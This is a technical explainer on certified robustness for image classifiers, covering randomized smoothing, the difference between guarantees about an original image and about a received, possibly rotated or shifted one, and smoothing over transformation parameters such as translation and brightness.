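# Reversible and irreversible input transformations and which robustness guarantees survive them

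## What a robustness guarantee says, and about which input

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bus". Most classifiers now in use are neural networks. They are accurate on ordinary photographs, but a small, well-chosen change to the input can alter the label, even when a person would see no difference. Research on this weakness has concentrated on additive perturbations, in which an attacker adds a small amount to the value of each pixel. Cruder changes also work. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that rotating or shifting a picture was enough to fool the best networks of the time. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) tested an attacker who tries 100 random angles of up to 30 degrees in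 either direction and keeps the most damaging one. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 26% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and from 76% to 56% on ImageNet, whose photographs span a thousand classes. Larger models also have this problem. In *When Relations Break* (2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all answered questions about how the objects in a picture relate less accurately when the picture was turned on its side.

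Suppose a photo reaches a classifier and someone may have rotated it on the way. The *original input* x is the photo before any transformation. A *transformation family* T(x, a) is a set of changes indexed by a parameter a. For rotation, the parameter is the angle, and T(x, 12°) is the photo turned by 12 degrees. For additive noise, the parameter is the whole perturbation δ, and T(x, δ) = x + δ. The attacker may use any parameter in an *allowed set* A, here every angle between −30° and 30°, and may know the classifier in full detail. The classifier gets the *received input* x′ = T(x, a). The defender, who runs the classifier, sees x′ but generally doesn't see x or learn the angle. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) remarks that the field's vocabulary implies no intent, so the "attacker" could be a tilted camera.

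Testing a classifier against attacks cannot prove it safe, because an untried attack may still succeed, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that looked sound at first. A *certificate* is a proof, sometimes one that holds only with high probability, that a prediction does not change over a stated set of inputs. It does not show that the prediction is correct and, as Brau and colleagues stress, a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong across the whole certified neighbourhood. An input without a certificate may still be safe, because deciding exactly whether a standard deep network's prediction is stable is an NP-complete problem, and practical methods therefore use conservative tests that can fail on safe inputs.

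### Randomized smoothing

Much of the work on certifying transformations builds on randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put into its standard form. The method takes any base classifier f and makes a new, *smoothed classifier* g out of it. To classify an image x, one adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the label that f gave most often. In symbols, g(x) is the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε follows the distribution N(0, σ²I) and σ sets the strength of the noise. Write p_A for the probability of the winning class and p_B for that of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose Euclidean length is below

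R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

The case of two classes shows why this works. Moving from x to x + δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that give class A the probability p_A at x, A loses the most votes when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumption about how f works inside. No larger radius can be guaranteed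 from p_A and p_B alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B would yield a smoothed classifier that changes its answer.

If σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f labels 80% of the noisy copies "dog" and 15% "wolf", then Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.04, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.88 = 0.47. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single pixel by about 120 of its 255 brightness steps, or a hundred pixels by about 12 steps each. Rotating the photo by a few degrees is usually a far larger perturbation, because it moves every edge. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that guarantees against additive perturbations are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

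Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and a fresh batch of 100,000 to count its votes. A standard confidence interval for proportions (the Clopper–Pearson interval) turns the count into a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. They then set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If 80,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "dog", the lower bound is 0.796 and the certified radius is 0.41. Most of the drop from 0.47 comes from replacing the runner-up's 15% with the full remainder, and sampling error accounts for only about 0.01.

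When the lower bound on p_A is not above one half, the procedure *abstains*, returning no class and no radius. A routine that returns only a label, and needs less computation, also abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it drew 100 samples and 1% when it drew 10,000. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the procedure cannot certify a radius above 1.5σ from 100 samples at this confidence level, or above about 3.8σ from 100,000.

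*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that tight bounds usually require 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A laboratory can do this once for a test set, but a defender who wants a certificate for each incoming photo has to repeat the runs every time.

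### The forward and the backward guarantee

A *forward guarantee* starts from the original. For the photo x and the allowed angles A it states that

f(T(x, a)) = f(x) for every a in A.

A rotation guarantee means that the rotated photo gets the same label as the upright one, whatever angle the attacker picks. Anyone who has the upright photo can try to establish this, by smoothing or other means. For example, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that verifies networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation of the images in a known dataset.

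A *backward guarantee* starts from what the defender has. For the received photo x′ it states that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x such that T(x, a) = x′ for some a in A.

If the received photo is an upright photo that was turned by at most 30 degrees, the guarantee is that the classifier would have given the upright photo the same label. The guarantee covers every possible original, and the set of these is called the inverse set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes an attacker who starts from the clean input and changes it, and a defender who starts from the received input and has to account for every clean input it could have come from.

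For additive noise, a single proof can cover both the received image and the original. If x′ lies within distance r of x, then x lies within distance r of x′, so a proof that the prediction is constant on the ball of radius r around x′ also covers x. Most work on certificates developed around this case, which may be why researchers seldom specify which input a guarantee is about. For the rotated photo, one could similarly certify x′ against further rotations of up to 30 degrees, which would cover the original if one of those rotations restored it. Fischer and colleagues point out that on a pixel grid this generally does not happen, because each rotation interpolates new pixel values from old ones and the resulting error remains after the image is turned back. The certificate for x′ would still be valid, but it might not cover the original.

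If x is forward-certified, the certificate covers x′, so f(x′) equals f(x), and a defender who runs the classifier on the turned photo gets the label that the upright one would have received. This holds whether or not the transformation is reversible. But whether the certificate exists depends on x, and the defender cannot run the certification procedure without the upright photo. Suppose 60 out of 100 upright photos are certifiable. No permitted rotation changes the label of those 60, but if the attacker starts from one of the other 40, some angle may flip the label. The defender cannot tell from the turned photo which group the original belonged to, and so cannot tell whether the guarantee applies.

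Even with additive noise, the forward guarantee can hold without the backward one if the classifier itself depends on the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that no single noise level σ works well for both small and large radii, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) derives the noise from the clean input x and holds it fixed for all perturbations of x. The paper states that the resulting guarantee applies to the clean input, and as a forward guarantee it is sound. But a defender who has only the received image x′ cannot work out which noise x would have called for, and noise chosen from x′ may define a different smoothed classifier from the one the proof covers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* solves this problem with a second smoothed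 model, which certifies that the chosen σ is constant on a ball around the input. The prediction is then safe within the smaller of that ball's radius and the classifier's own certified radius. Because the defender can check both at the received image, the guarantee also works backwards.

There is some disagreement over how much a backward guarantee is worth. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove for additive noise that an input which passes the check at the time of use is not an adversarial example, meaning an input altered to change the label. Cullen and colleagues object that adversarial examples can also earn certificates, so a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has tampered with the input. The two positions are compatible because the proof covers only attackers who stay within the allowed set, here the certified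 radius, and Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction stays constant under this assumption. An attacker who goes further can move the image well inside the region of a wrong class, where it easily earns a certificate. Similarly, a backward guarantee for angles up to 30 degrees does not apply to a photo that someone turned by 50, and the defender cannot tell from the certificate which case applies.

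### What a score on a clean test set measures

Fischer and colleagues distinguish *distributional* from *individual* guarantees, which closely matches the distinction between forward and backward guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a robustness score computed offline on a test set of known originals and read as an expectation for new images from the same source. An individual guarantee is a certificate computed online for the particular input that has arrived, which an attacker may already have changed. Forward certificates are enough for a distributional guarantee, but an individual one requires a backward guarantee. According to Fischer and colleagues, earlier methods for certifying rotations with interpolation gave only distributional guarantees, and they designed their own defences to close that gap.

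The usual score is *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies for a stated allowed set. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% on ImageNet for additive perturbations of length up to 0.5 (the radius), with a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0 their best result was 12%. Those figures are now a historical baseline. The strongest results at small radii come from systems that clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Requiring a correct label can lower the score substantially. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70% of images at radius 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one image in seven had a provably stable but wrong label.

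Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's expected accuracy under any norm-bounded attack is at least its certified accuracy on the clean distribution, assuming that the allowed perturbations do not change the true labels. The same reasoning applies to the rotated photo. If the classifier labels an original correctly and is certified on it for all angles up to 30 degrees, it still gives the correct label after any such rotation. Its accuracy under these rotations is therefore at least the fraction of originals that meet both conditions, provided that rotation does not change the true label, as turning a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees would. The argument does not require reversing the transformation, so a distributional guarantee is available even for irreversible changes. That may be enough for an operator who cares only about the error rate over a large stream of photos.

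The score is still an estimate from a sample, and it is less stable than published comparisons suggest. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines networks that differ only in their training seed. Certified robustness varied more across these networks than accuracy did, and the variation was larger than most of the improvements reported in the field. Seeds that scored above average on one test set did not always do so on a second.

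An operator who has to act on single photos can also use an intermediate kind of guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the slow smoothing certificate with a fast test that they tune on a set of clean images. The test inspects the received input, as an individual guarantee would require, but its guarantee is an average over many future inputs. The share of inputs that it approves even though an attack has flipped the prediction stays below a chosen level. With that level at 5%, the measured share on ImageNet was 2.3%, and the certification step took one run of the network instead of 1,950. The bound does not hold for any particular input, class or subgroup, so a photo from a rare class may run a much higher risk than the average.

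## When stability around the received input covers the original

A defender who has only the received photo x′ can still prove how a classifier labels nearby images. Smoothing, for example, gives a ball around x′ in which the smoothed classifier's label is constant. Such a proof establishes the classifier's label for the unseen original only if the original lies in the region the proof covers.

### The covering condition

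The inverse set of x′, which contains every possible original, is

S(x′) = {x : T(x, a) = x′ for some a in A}.

Suppose a certificate proves that f is constant on a region C containing x′. If S(x′) lies inside C, the backward guarantee holds, because every x in S(x′) is also in C and therefore f(x) = f(x′).

The condition does not depend on how the defender obtained C. Often the defender picks a set B of parameters and certifies x′ against every transformation with a parameter in B, so C consists of the inputs T(x′, b) for b in B. The condition then requires that every possible original x equals T(x′, b) for some b in B. B may, and sometimes must, differ from the attacker's allowed set A.

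No weaker condition is enough when the classifier is a black box about which the defender knows only the certificate. Suppose that one possible original z lies outside C. Let h be a classifier that returns the label f(x′) everywhere in C and some other label everywhere else. Then h is constant on C, as the certificate requires, but h(z) differs from h(x′). The defender cannot rule out that f behaves like h, so the certificate alone cannot establish the backward guarantee. This holds even if z differs from an image in C by only one brightness step in one pixel.

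The conclusion drawn from h also holds for smoothed classifiers, even though they cannot follow an arbitrary boundary. The optimality result of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter shows that the vote shares at x′ cannot determine the label of an original beyond the certified radius.

The condition is easier to meet if knowledge about the network enlarges the region or knowledge about the originals shrinks the inverse set. If the network's design guarantees that quarter turns never affect its output, the defender can add the turned copies of every image in C to the region. A camera that records brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255 cannot have produced an original with a pixel at 270, so the defender can exclude such candidates from the inverse set.

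### Why additive noise passes

For additive noise of length at most r, the inverse set is the ball of radius r around x′, so certifying x′ against further noise of length at most r covers exactly the possible originals. This argument uses only the symmetry of distance, so it holds for every norm and also for the edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

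Zargarbashi and colleagues state the general rule with what they call the inverse ball. If B(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x, the inverse ball at x′ is

B⁻¹(x′) = {x : x′ ∈ B(x)},

which is the inverse set in other notation. They apply the certificate at the time of use to B⁻¹. For a symmetric ball B⁻¹ = B, and the distinction disappears. It reappears as soon as the attacker can move in one direction only. Suppose that the attacker may brighten each pixel by up to 10 steps but may not darken any. Every possible original is then darker than x′, or equal to it, and a certificate against further brightening covers the wrong images. In the same way, a defender who expects inserted words has to certify against deletions.

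The shape of the certified ball also matters. Suppose the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, while the defender has certified a Euclidean ball. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of ε√150,528, or about 388ε. A certified radius of 0.47 therefore covers the inverse set only for ε up to about 0.0012, less than a third of one brightness step. Cullen and colleagues derive the general conversion between norms and warn that such mismatches can create an unfounded sense of security.

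*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) builds a defence on the symmetry of distance. The method, Counter-Attack, searches within distance ε of each received input for an input with a different label. If it finds one, it flags the received input instead of classifying it. Suppose an attacker changes the label by moving x to x′, with a step no longer than ε. Because distance is symmetric, x is also within ε of x′, so an exact search will find an input with a different label and the method will flag x′. The argument would fail if an attacker could reach x′ from x but the search could not get from x′ back to x.

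An exact search takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi prove that it is NP-hard in the worst case, and they tested it on networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Even there, the solver could not determine the exact distance to the nearest label change for 12% of the handwritten digits and 16% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. A pool of ordinary attacks was much quicker and overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average. Overestimates are dangerous, though, because they can let through an input that the exact search would have flagged.

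Even for additive noise, certifying from x′ can fail where certifying from the original would succeed. By the smoothing bound, moving an image a distance r lowers its certified radius by at most r, if we ignore sampling error. So if the original has radius R, the received input has radius at least R − r. The backward guarantee requires radius r at x′, so the defender can count on it only when R is at least 2r. In the ImageNet experiments of Zargarbashi and colleagues, 65% of the images had a certified radius of at least 0.25 and 55% had one of at least 0.5. Against an attack of length 0.25, the forward guarantee therefore holds for 65 images in 100, but for up to ten of those an attacker might be able to prevent the defender from proving at x′ that the label is stable, even though it is.

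### Three properties called "reversible"

Calling a transformation reversible may mean that the defender can compute x from x′, that an allowed change leads from x′ back to x, or that the family of transformations is closed under composition. These properties are different enough that confusing them can lead to mistakes.

To compute x, the defender has to know which change was made, and that change must not turn two different originals into the same result. A scanner that always brightens a page by 20 steps meets both requirements, as long as no pixel reaches pure white. The defender can subtract 20 and classify the original directly, without a certificate. With additive noise, the defender could subtract δ if they knew it, but the attacker keeps it secret. Additive noise still has a backward guarantee, so such a guarantee doesn't require the defender to be able to compute x.

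Every allowed change can be undone by an allowed change if, for every original x and every a in A, there is some b in A such that T(T(x, a), b) = x. This is the covering condition for a defender who certifies x′ against the attacker's own allowed set. The defender does not need to find b, because the certificate covers every change in A. The scanner does not meet this condition, because its only allowed change is +20, and applying that again moves the page further from the original.

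Composition is about what happens when one applies two changes in a row. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, call a family *resolvable* if applying a and then b always equals a single change with a combined parameter:

T(T(x, a), b) = T(x, γₐ(b)).

γₐ must also be smooth and send different values of b to different results. The family is *additive* if γₐ(b) = a + b. Composition matters for smoothing over parameters, where the classifier takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of its input. The copies of x′ have been transformed twice. If the family composes, each of them is also a copy of x transformed once, so the vote at x′ can be compared with the vote at x.

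A family of transformations can be closed under composition even if its members cannot undo one another. Two Gaussian blurs equal one blur whose strength is the sum of theirs, but strengths are never negative, so no further blur restores the sharp picture. Single-pixel overwrites are not closed under composition, because two overwrites at different pixels do not equal one. But another overwrite can undo any of them by writing the old value back, so a certificate against all single-pixel changes of x′ covers the original.

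Part of this difference is easy to miss because of the terms used in the literature. Fischer and colleagues call a transformation composable if its parameters add for all real values, including negative ones. As long as the parameter 0 leaves the picture unchanged, a change by −a undoes a change by a, so every such transformation has an inverse. This is why they can list individual guarantees among the benefits of composable transformations. Li and colleagues' definition allows a parameter range that contains only non-negative numbers, so it includes blur. Someone who applied Fischer and colleagues' conclusion to Li and colleagues' category would wrongly infer that certifying a blurred photo against further blur covers the sharp one.

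### Allowed sets without inverses

Even when every change in a family has an inverse in the same family, the inverse may lie outside the allowed set. Li and colleagues test scaling of up to 30% in either direction, by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. A picture shrunk to 0.7 of its size needs a factor of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 to return to its original size, which is outside that range. A picture enlarged by 1.3 needs a factor of 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77, which is allowed. If we ignore for now what resampling does to the pixels, a certificate for x′ over factors from 0.7 to 1.3 therefore covers the original unless the attacker used a factor below about 0.77.

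The defender can fix this by certifying x′ over the inverses, which are the factors from 0.77 to 1.43. This certificate is harder to obtain because the range extends further above 1. The defender can also keep the original certificate and claim robustness only against attackers limited to factors from 0.77 to 1.3, since that range contains the inverse of every factor in it. Contrast changes measured in percent have the same problem. A 40% reduction multiplies every pixel value by 0.6, and undoing it takes a 67% increase.

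Writing the contrast factor as e^k avoids the problem, because k and −k cancel and the range from −0.4 to 0.4 is symmetric. A brightness shift b is symmetric too. Surprisingly, the combination of the two is not. Li and colleagues define it as

T(x, (k, b)) = e^k(x + b),

which adds the brightness shift first and then multiplies. Solving x′ = e^k(x + b) for x gives

x = e^(−k)x′ − b = e^(−k)(x′ − e^k b).

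The inverse has the parameters −k and −e^k b. Undoing the two steps directly would mean dividing by e^k and then subtracting b. But transformations in this family always shift before they multiply, so the inverse has to subtract e^k b instead of b.

If the allowed set is |k| ≤ 0.4 and |b| ≤ 0.1, an attacker can use k = 0.4 and b = 0.1. Since e^0.4 = 1.49, undoing this requires k = −0.4 and a shift of −0.149, which lies outside the set. A pixel of value 0.5 becomes 1.49 × 0.6 = 0.895, which is below 1 and so isn't clipped. If the defender applies k = −0.4 with the largest allowed negative shift, −0.1, the pixel returns to 0.533. Every pixel ends up about 0.033, or eight brightness steps, too bright. No other allowed pair recovers the original, because only k = −0.4 restores the differences between pixels. The defender has to extend the range of b to ±0.149 for the certificate to cover every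 original.

This does not make the results of Li and colleagues wrong. They state their goal for the clean input, and a forward guarantee does not need inverses. But it would be a mistake to run the same certificate, with the same ranges, on a photo that an attacker has already transformed and treat the result as applying to the original.

### A guarantee on average instead of a covering region

The proxy certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues needs no covering region because it bounds only how often, on average, the fast test approves a flipped label. They calibrate the test before deployment on n clean, unlabelled images, between 200 and 500 in their experiments. They run the ordinary smoothing certificate once on each image at the chosen radius r. They also add one draw of noise to each image, run the network once on the noisy image, and record the score for the predicted class. The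 fast test approves an image if this score exceeds a threshold λ.

An approval can do harm only if smoothing refused the image, because no allowed change flips the label of a certified one. Let m(λ) be the number of calibration images that smoothing refuses and the proxy approves. For a tolerated error rate α, the method picks the lowest λ with

(m(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7%. The target is stricter than 5% because an attacker can alter an image to raise its chance of approval. The smoothing bound limits that increase, so a rate of 2.7% on clean images can rise to at most 5% under attack.

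To label a received photo x′, the defender takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, and uses one more noisy copy to decide whether to approve the photo. If the label at x′ differs from the label at the original x, x cannot have been certifiable. Approved inputs with a changed label are therefore no more common than approved inputs with uncertifiable originals, and the calibration keeps the rate of the latter low. The argument relies on a forward certificate for x that nobody computes, but it does require the unseen originals to come from the same source as the calibration images.

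| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Share of images certified | Network runs for the certificate | Network runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy first, smoothing if it refuses | 72.4% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

The combined procedure certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than smoothing does, but this is not a gain in robustness. The extra images passed the proxy check but were not certified by smoothing, and their share equals the measured error rate. Some of them may still be stable, so the true rate of harmful approvals could be lower.

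The savings shrink at larger radii. At radius 0.5, the proxy alone certifies 29% of the images, compared with 55% for smoothing, and the combined procedure still takes about 1,500 runs. At 0.75, the proxy certifies none. The right-hand side of the inequality is then below 0.1%, while the left-hand side is at least 1/(n + 1), so a usable threshold would require more than a thousand calibration images.

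The share of approvals that are false also varies widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with 4% for ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a bounded error, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate.

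The argument reasons forward from the original, so it does not obviously require a reversible transformation. It requires forward certificates for the calibration images and a limit on how much an allowed change can raise the chance of approval. A blur could in principle meet both requirements. The published experiments cover only additive noise and inserted words, so they don't show how well this would work for other changes.

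### What a backward guarantee leaves open

A defender with a full backward guarantee knows that the classifier would have given the original input the same label. Cullen and colleagues object that users tend to think a certificate guarantees more than this. A certified radius bounds only the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and if the photo is adversarial, that label may be the correct one.

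Suppose a classifier ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75 every time. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every photo with a radius of 0.34. For additive noise within that radius, the backward guarantee is true for every photo, but it is useless because the classifier's output doesn't depend on the photo.

The objection is sound, but a backward guarantee still narrows down where an error can come from. If a certified label is wrong and the attacker stayed within the allowed set, the classifier would also have been wrong about the untouched photo. An attacker can still lower the accuracy among certified inputs without changing any certified label, by pushing correctly classified photos towards a boundary until they lose their certificates and leaving the misclassified ones alone.

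Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable and actionable information for detecting attacks is the absence of a certificate. Even that is a poor sign of an attack. Smoothing refused 30% of the unaltered ImageNet photos at radius 0.14, so if attacks are rare, nearly all refusals will involve unaltered inputs. Marro and Lombardi propose only to reject a flagged input or pass it to a slower, more robust model, such as a human. This makes sense whether or not anyone has tampered with the input, although an attacker can still cause a nuisance by provoking flags, which their theorem does not count as a successful attack.

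The guarantee also depends on the attacker's limits. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding an unflagged adversarial input beyond the radius ε is, in the worst case, a harder kind of problem than running the check, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. They add that finding one is probably easy in practice when the attacker can go far beyond ε. Publishing certificates may make it easier still. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a certified radius to narrow the search, and they advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

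### Common transformations compared

The table shows which of the three properties typical allowed sets have. The property in the middle column determines whether certifying x′ against the attacker's own allowed set covers the original. Except in the row on pixel grids, the entries hold when pixel values are exact, no values are clipped and nothing is lost at the image border.

| Transformation and allowed set | Can the defender compute x from x′? | Does an allowed change lead from x′ back to x? | Does the family compose? |
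|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise of length at most r | No, the noise is secret | Yes | Yes, additively |
| Brightening by exactly 20 steps | Yes | No | Yes, additively |
| Brightness shift within ±0.1 | Only if the shift is known | Yes | Yes, additively |
| Brightness and contrast, e^k(x + b), with k within ±0.4 and b within ±0.1 | Only if k and b are known | Not always | Yes, but not additively |
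| Scaling by 0.7 to 1.3, ideal picture | Only if the factor is known | Not for factors below 0.77 | Yes, the factors multiply |
| Rotation within ±30°, ideal picture | Only if the angle is known | Yes | Yes, additively |
| Rotation within ±30°, pixel grid with interpolation | Not exactly, in general | Not in general | No |
| Gaussian blur up to a fixed strength | Not reliably, even if the strength is known | No | Yes, additively |
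| Overwriting one pixel, or one patch of fixed size | No | Yes | No |
| Inserting up to r words | No | No, it takes deletions | Yes |

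## Smoothing over the parameters of translation, brightness and contrast

Brightening an ImageNet picture by 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, moves it a Euclidean distance of about 39, because all 150,528 values change. Smoothing with pixel noise cannot certify robustness at that distance. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be above 10, and noise that strong would leave nothing of the picture. But the attacker chose only one number, the brightness change, so the defender can randomize that number instead of the pixels.

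The results below hold for ideal images, in which pixel values are exact, unbounded real numbers and nothing disappears at the border.

### From pixels to parameters

Suppose someone may have shifted a photo x. To classify it, the defender shifts it by random horizontal and vertical amounts and runs the base classifier f on the result. As with pixel noise, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f returns most often over many such copies T(x, ε), where ε follows N(0, σ²I). But ε now has two components instead of 150,528, and σ is measured in pixels of displacement. For brightness, ε is a single number.

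Fischer and colleagues prove that the guarantee for pixel noise carries over to every family in which applying a and then b equals applying a + b. With p_A and p_B now taken from the vote over random shifts, g(T(x, a)) = g(x) for every a whose length is below the same radius,

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The radius is more useful here because a shifted or brightened photo still shows its subject clearly. A network trained on such copies can label most of them correctly even when σ is large, so p_A stays high.

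The guarantee covers only the transformation the defender randomizes. A classifier smoothed over translations has no certificate against brightness changes or even slight pixel noise.

### Why the votes at x′ are also votes at x

Let x′ = T(x, a) be the received photo. The probability that one of its random copies gets the label c is

P(f(T(x′, ε)) = c) = P(f(T(T(x, a), ε)) = c) = P(f(T(x, a + ε)) = c).

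The first step replaces x′ with the shifted original, and the second merges the two shifts into one. If the attacker moves the photo 6 pixels to the right and the defender's random draw moves it 4 to the left, the result is the original moved 2 to the right. Since ε follows N(0, σ²I), the sum a + ε follows N(a, σ²I). Smoothing the received photo is therefore the same as smoothing the original with random shifts centred on a instead of zero.

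For a fixed original, the label that f gives a copy depends only on the total shift, which is a point in the plane. The share p_A is the probability that a shift drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero gives label A. Moving the Gaussian's centre to a changes this probability, and the certificate has to bound the loss whichever shifts give A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter solved this problem for pixel noise, and their bound also holds in two dimensions, so A's share of the votes is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖a‖/σ).

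Li and colleagues extend the argument to all resolvable transformations, whose combined parameter γₐ(b) need not be a + b. The votes at x′ are then votes at x with parameters distributed as γₐ(ε). To find A's smallest possible share of these votes, let Λ(z) be the density of γₐ(ε) at z divided by the density of ε at z. In the worst case, the classifier assigns A to the parameter values with the lowest Λ, until these have total probability p_A under the distribution of ε. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, their total probability under the distribution of γₐ(ε) is the lower bound on A's share. A similar calculation gives the largest share that any other class can reach, and the prediction is safe if A's lower bound is higher.

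The same calculation works for distributions other than the Gaussian. Li and colleagues derive the radius for several of them. For a single additive parameter, with a standard deviation of 10 in each case and p_B = 1 − p_A, their formulas give these radii:

| Smoothing distribution | Radius at p_A = 0.80 | Radius at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.4 | 23.3 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 6.5 | 27.7 |
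| Uniform | 10.4 | 17.0 |

The uniform distribution gives the largest radius when p_A is 80% and the smallest when it is 99%. This comparison assumes that p_A is the same under all three distributions, which may not be true for a real network. For changes that go in only one direction, such as blur, the defender needs distributions with no negative values.

### A shift of 23 pixels, from either side

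If σ = 10 pixels and 99% of the shifted copies of a photo get the label "dog", then with p_B = 0.01 the radius is 5 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 23 pixels.

If the photo is the untouched original, this is a forward guarantee that no shift shorter than 23 pixels, in any direction, changes the label. If the photo is the received one, the certificate covers every picture within a 23-pixel shift of it. The shift −a undoes a shift a and has the same length, so these pictures include the original whenever the attacker moved it by less than 23 pixels. The backward guarantee therefore holds with the same radius.

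The formula is the same for the original and the received photo, but the vote shares may differ. If "dog" gets 99% of the votes on the original and the attacker shifts the photo by 10 pixels, the theorem guarantees only that "dog" keeps 90.8% on the received photo. That gives a radius of 13, which still covers the 10-pixel shift. After a 20-pixel shift, the guaranteed share is 62.8% and the radius is 3, so the defender may be unable to prove that the label is right, even though it is.

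The defender can also use a different σ for each direction. The condition for p_B = 1 − p_A then becomes

√((a₁/σ₁)² + (a₂/σ₂)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A),

and the certified shifts form an ellipse instead of a disc. This suits a camera that shakes mostly sideways. Because an ellipse centred on zero contains −a whenever it contains a, the two guarantees still agree.

Fischer and colleagues also prove a version for a defender who cannot run f exactly but has a stand-in that behaves like f with probability at least 1 − ρ. This version subtracts ρ from p_A and adds ρ to p_B. In the example, ρ = 0.01 would reduce the radius from 23 to about 21 pixels. The version matters when shifts or rotations compose only approximately.

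In practice, Li and colleagues round each random shift to the nearest whole pixel. The argument still holds if the attacker also moves the picture by whole pixels, because rounding a + ε then gives a plus the rounded ε. Rounding also allows a simpler method, in which a defender could try all of the roughly 31,000 whole-pixel shifts of at most 100 pixels and check that the output of f never changes. Li and colleagues did this with their own trained networks and certified 43.2% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 50.0% for smoothing. Exhaustive search fails if even one shift changes the label, whereas smoothing tolerates a few such shifts.

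### Brightness together with contrast

A pure brightness shift b adds the same number to every pixel and behaves exactly like a one-dimensional translation. With σ = 0.4 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.93 in either direction. Contrast alone is just as simple if the factor is written as e^k, because applying two contrast changes in a row adds their exponents.

For the combination e^k(x + b), which composes but is not additive, applying (k, b) and then (k′, b′) gives

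e^(k′)(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

The contrast parameters add up to k + k′. The brightness parameter becomes b + e^(−k)b′, because the later shift acts on an image whose contrast has already changed. If the defender draws k′ with standard deviation σ and b′ with standard deviation τ, the brightness draws relative to the original image centre on b and have standard deviation e^(−k)τ. The attack therefore changes the spread of the parameter distribution as well as its centre.

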